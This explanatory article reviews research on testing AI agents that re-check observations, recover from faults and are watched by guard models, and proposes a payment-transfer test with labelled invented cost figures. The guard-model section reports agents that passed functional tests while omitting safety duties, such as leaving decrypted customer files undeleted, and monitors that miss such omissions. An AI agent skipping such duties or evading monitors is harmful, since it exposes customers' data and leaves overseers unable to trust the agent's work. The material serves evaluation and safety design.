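Agents that look again may succeed more often simply because they are better agents. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by continuing the same run twice from the same point, once with a fresh look and once without. The paper calls the look a rescue if it turns a failure into a success, and a harm if it does the reverse.

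One experiment ran Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. In 106 tasks where the agent had just received an observation that was two steps out of date, looking again rescued 17 runs and harmed 10, a net gain of 7. Where the observation was correct, looking again rescued 2 runs and harmed 6, a net loss of 4. Both net effects are small enough to be due to chance, and both were smaller in a second set of 100 tasks.

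Another control hid the result of the look from the agent. In one comparison with outdated observations, an ordinary look raised success by 13.4 percentage points, a look with a hidden result by 10.5, and an instruction to replan by 1.5. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the new information. Perhaps the extra step interrupted a bad routine, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

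Xiao and colleagues then trained a small program to decide when to look again. Over 300 runs, the success rate rose from 70.3% to 73.3%. The program rescued 11 runs that would otherwise have failed and caused 2 others to fail. It never triggered another look when the observation was correct.

The value of a check also depends on when the fault occurs. *UndoBench* pairs each faulty run with a normal run of the same task and measures recovery only where the normal run succeeded, so tasks the agent couldn't do anyway don't count as failed recoveries. In an additional test on four workflows, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered at the following rates with two methods built into the harness.

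| When the fault occurred | Retry without checking | Check, then retry if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything changed | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43.1% | 75.0% |

Checking made no difference when nothing had changed, since a retry was safe anyway. It helped most when the change was complete and only the reply was missing. The 25.9% came entirely from one cloud deployment, where the check showed that the new service was already running. In the other three workflows, the check couldn't detect the partial change or the agent had no suitable way to repair it. A test should therefore give the agent something useful to do when a check finds a problem. Otherwise, a failure is weak evidence about whether the agent looked.

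### Errors that agents fix by themselves

A forced check adds little if the agent would soon have found the problem anyway. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents recovered from 725 of them without help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop and browser tasks from OSWorld and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median recovery took two steps on OSWorld and three in the web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

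Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they fixed every error, but only 18.0% where they fixed some of the errors and 20.6% where they fixed none.

Recovering in two steps is too late for the purchasing agent if its next step is to cancel the standby order. To account for this, the earlier rule for a single check can use p(1 − r) instead of p, where r is the chance that the agent would find and fix the fault before the follow-on action. With a 1% failure rate, a forced check before the cancellation is still worthwhile unless r is above about 97%.

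Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified 59 to 75% of the errors that agents never fixed, depending on the model. But the researchers gave the program the location of each error, which a harness wouldn't have if a payment failed silently. They also didn't test whether intervening at those points would improve the results.

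### Duties left undone

Some developers use a separate model, called a guard model, to watch an agent for unsafe behaviour. Guard models usually look for forbidden actions, so they can miss a required action that never happened. Feng, Zhang and colleagues call these missing actions unfulfilled obligations in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026). For example, an agent might decrypt a customer file for a repair and never delete the readable copy.

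They first examined coding runs by GLM-5.3 that had passed their functional tests. According to labels from another model, 56.9% of these runs had a safety failure that involved an omitted duty, and 30.0% had one that involved a forbidden action. They then built ObligationBench from 240 real runs, half of them with omissions. Claude Opus 4.8 found 49.0% of the omitted duties, the most of any existing model, and no existing model produced exactly the right list in more than 10.0% of runs. A guard trained on 40,000 synthetic examples found 57.5% of the omitted duties and produced exactly the right list in 21.7% of runs. A version of this guard raised an agent's rate of secure task completion from 6.5% to 15.1%.

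Checking the payment before cancelling with B is a duty in this sense. A guard could flag that the agent skipped the check, but ObligationBench grades guards on finished runs, and by then the standby order would already be cancelled. The guard would have to review the run just before the cancellation. It would also need testing outside coding, the only field that Feng and colleagues covered.

### A test for the payment example

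Nobody has run the following test, which combines several of these designs. The agent sends the transfer at 5 p.m. and receives a message that the bank has accepted it. The next action needs a manager's approval, which arrives at 9 a.m. The simulator picks one of four worlds.

| World | Bank's record at 5 p.m. | Bank's record at 9 a.m. | Cancel the standby order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, no later change | Paid | Paid | Yes |
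| Settled, then returned | Paid | Returned | No |
| Not settled, no later change | Pending | Pending | No |
| Not settled, then settled | Pending | Paid | Yes |

In the third world, the transfer fails later that day. The agent can't tell which world it is in without querying the bank, and a query at 5 p.m. still leaves two possibilities.

The next action is the cancellation in half the runs and the note in the accounts in the other half. The losses are the same as before. The task gives the firm's real failure rate of 1%, so the agent should check before the cancellation but not before the note. The simulator still uses each world equally often, because failures at the real rate would be too rare to measure.

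Simple scripts show why the test needs more than a final score. For the cancellation, a script that never looks and always cancels is right in two of the four worlds. So is one that looks only at 5 p.m., and so is one that always holds. Only a script that looks at 9 a.m. is right in all four. Five measures tell these agents apart:

- **Looked in time:** the share of runs in which the agent reads the record of this transfer after the approval and before the next action. A query about a different payment doesn't count. In AGIBenchmark, 12 of the 60 runs that a simple match on tool names had counted as checks did not qualify on closer inspection.
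- **Acted on what it saw:** the share of runs in which the agent cancels after reading "paid", minus the share in which it cancels after reading "pending" or "returned". As in the LOOKOUT tests, the tester restarts each run from the moment of the look and changes only the reading.
- **Harm:** the loss from actions the agent takes while A does not have the money. The tester calculates it from a log of every effect, so a cancellation still counts if B later reinstates the order.
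- **False alarms:** the share of safe actions that the agent holds or passes to a person.
- **Added cost:** the extra fees, time and steps compared with an agent that goes straight ahead.

The tester should calculate all five separately for the cancellation and the note. For harm and cost, the tester should then weight the results from each world by how often that world occurs in practice. As in ShiftGuard, some runs should also include a harmless overnight change, such as a new phone number for A, to show whether the agent stops needlessly.

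### How the cost of looking changes the ranking

Which agent does best on this test depends on how much each look costs. The figures below are invented. They cover 100 follow-on actions (10 cancellations and 90 notes) and use the earlier error rates and losses for the payment example. The always-check agent looks before every action, while the selective agent looks before nine of the ten cancellations and none of the notes.

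| Expected total cost (invented) | A look costs $0.10 | A look costs $2 | A look costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks | $120 | $310 | $1,110 |
| Checks selectively | $169 | $186 | $258 |
| Never checks | $1,018 | $1,018 | $1,018 |

The always-check agent costs less overall than the selective agent only when a look costs less than about 64 cents. At $10 a look, checking everything costs even more than never checking. Whatever the price of a look, wrong actions cost the firm about $51 with the always-check agent and $163 with the selective one, so a test that measured only harm would always rank the always-check agent higher.

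Most of the selective agent's harm comes from the one cancellation in ten that it fails to check. If it checked all ten, it would do better than the always-check agent even if looking used no resources, because it would avoid false alarms on the notes. A developer with these results would do better to fix that omission than to make the agent check everything.
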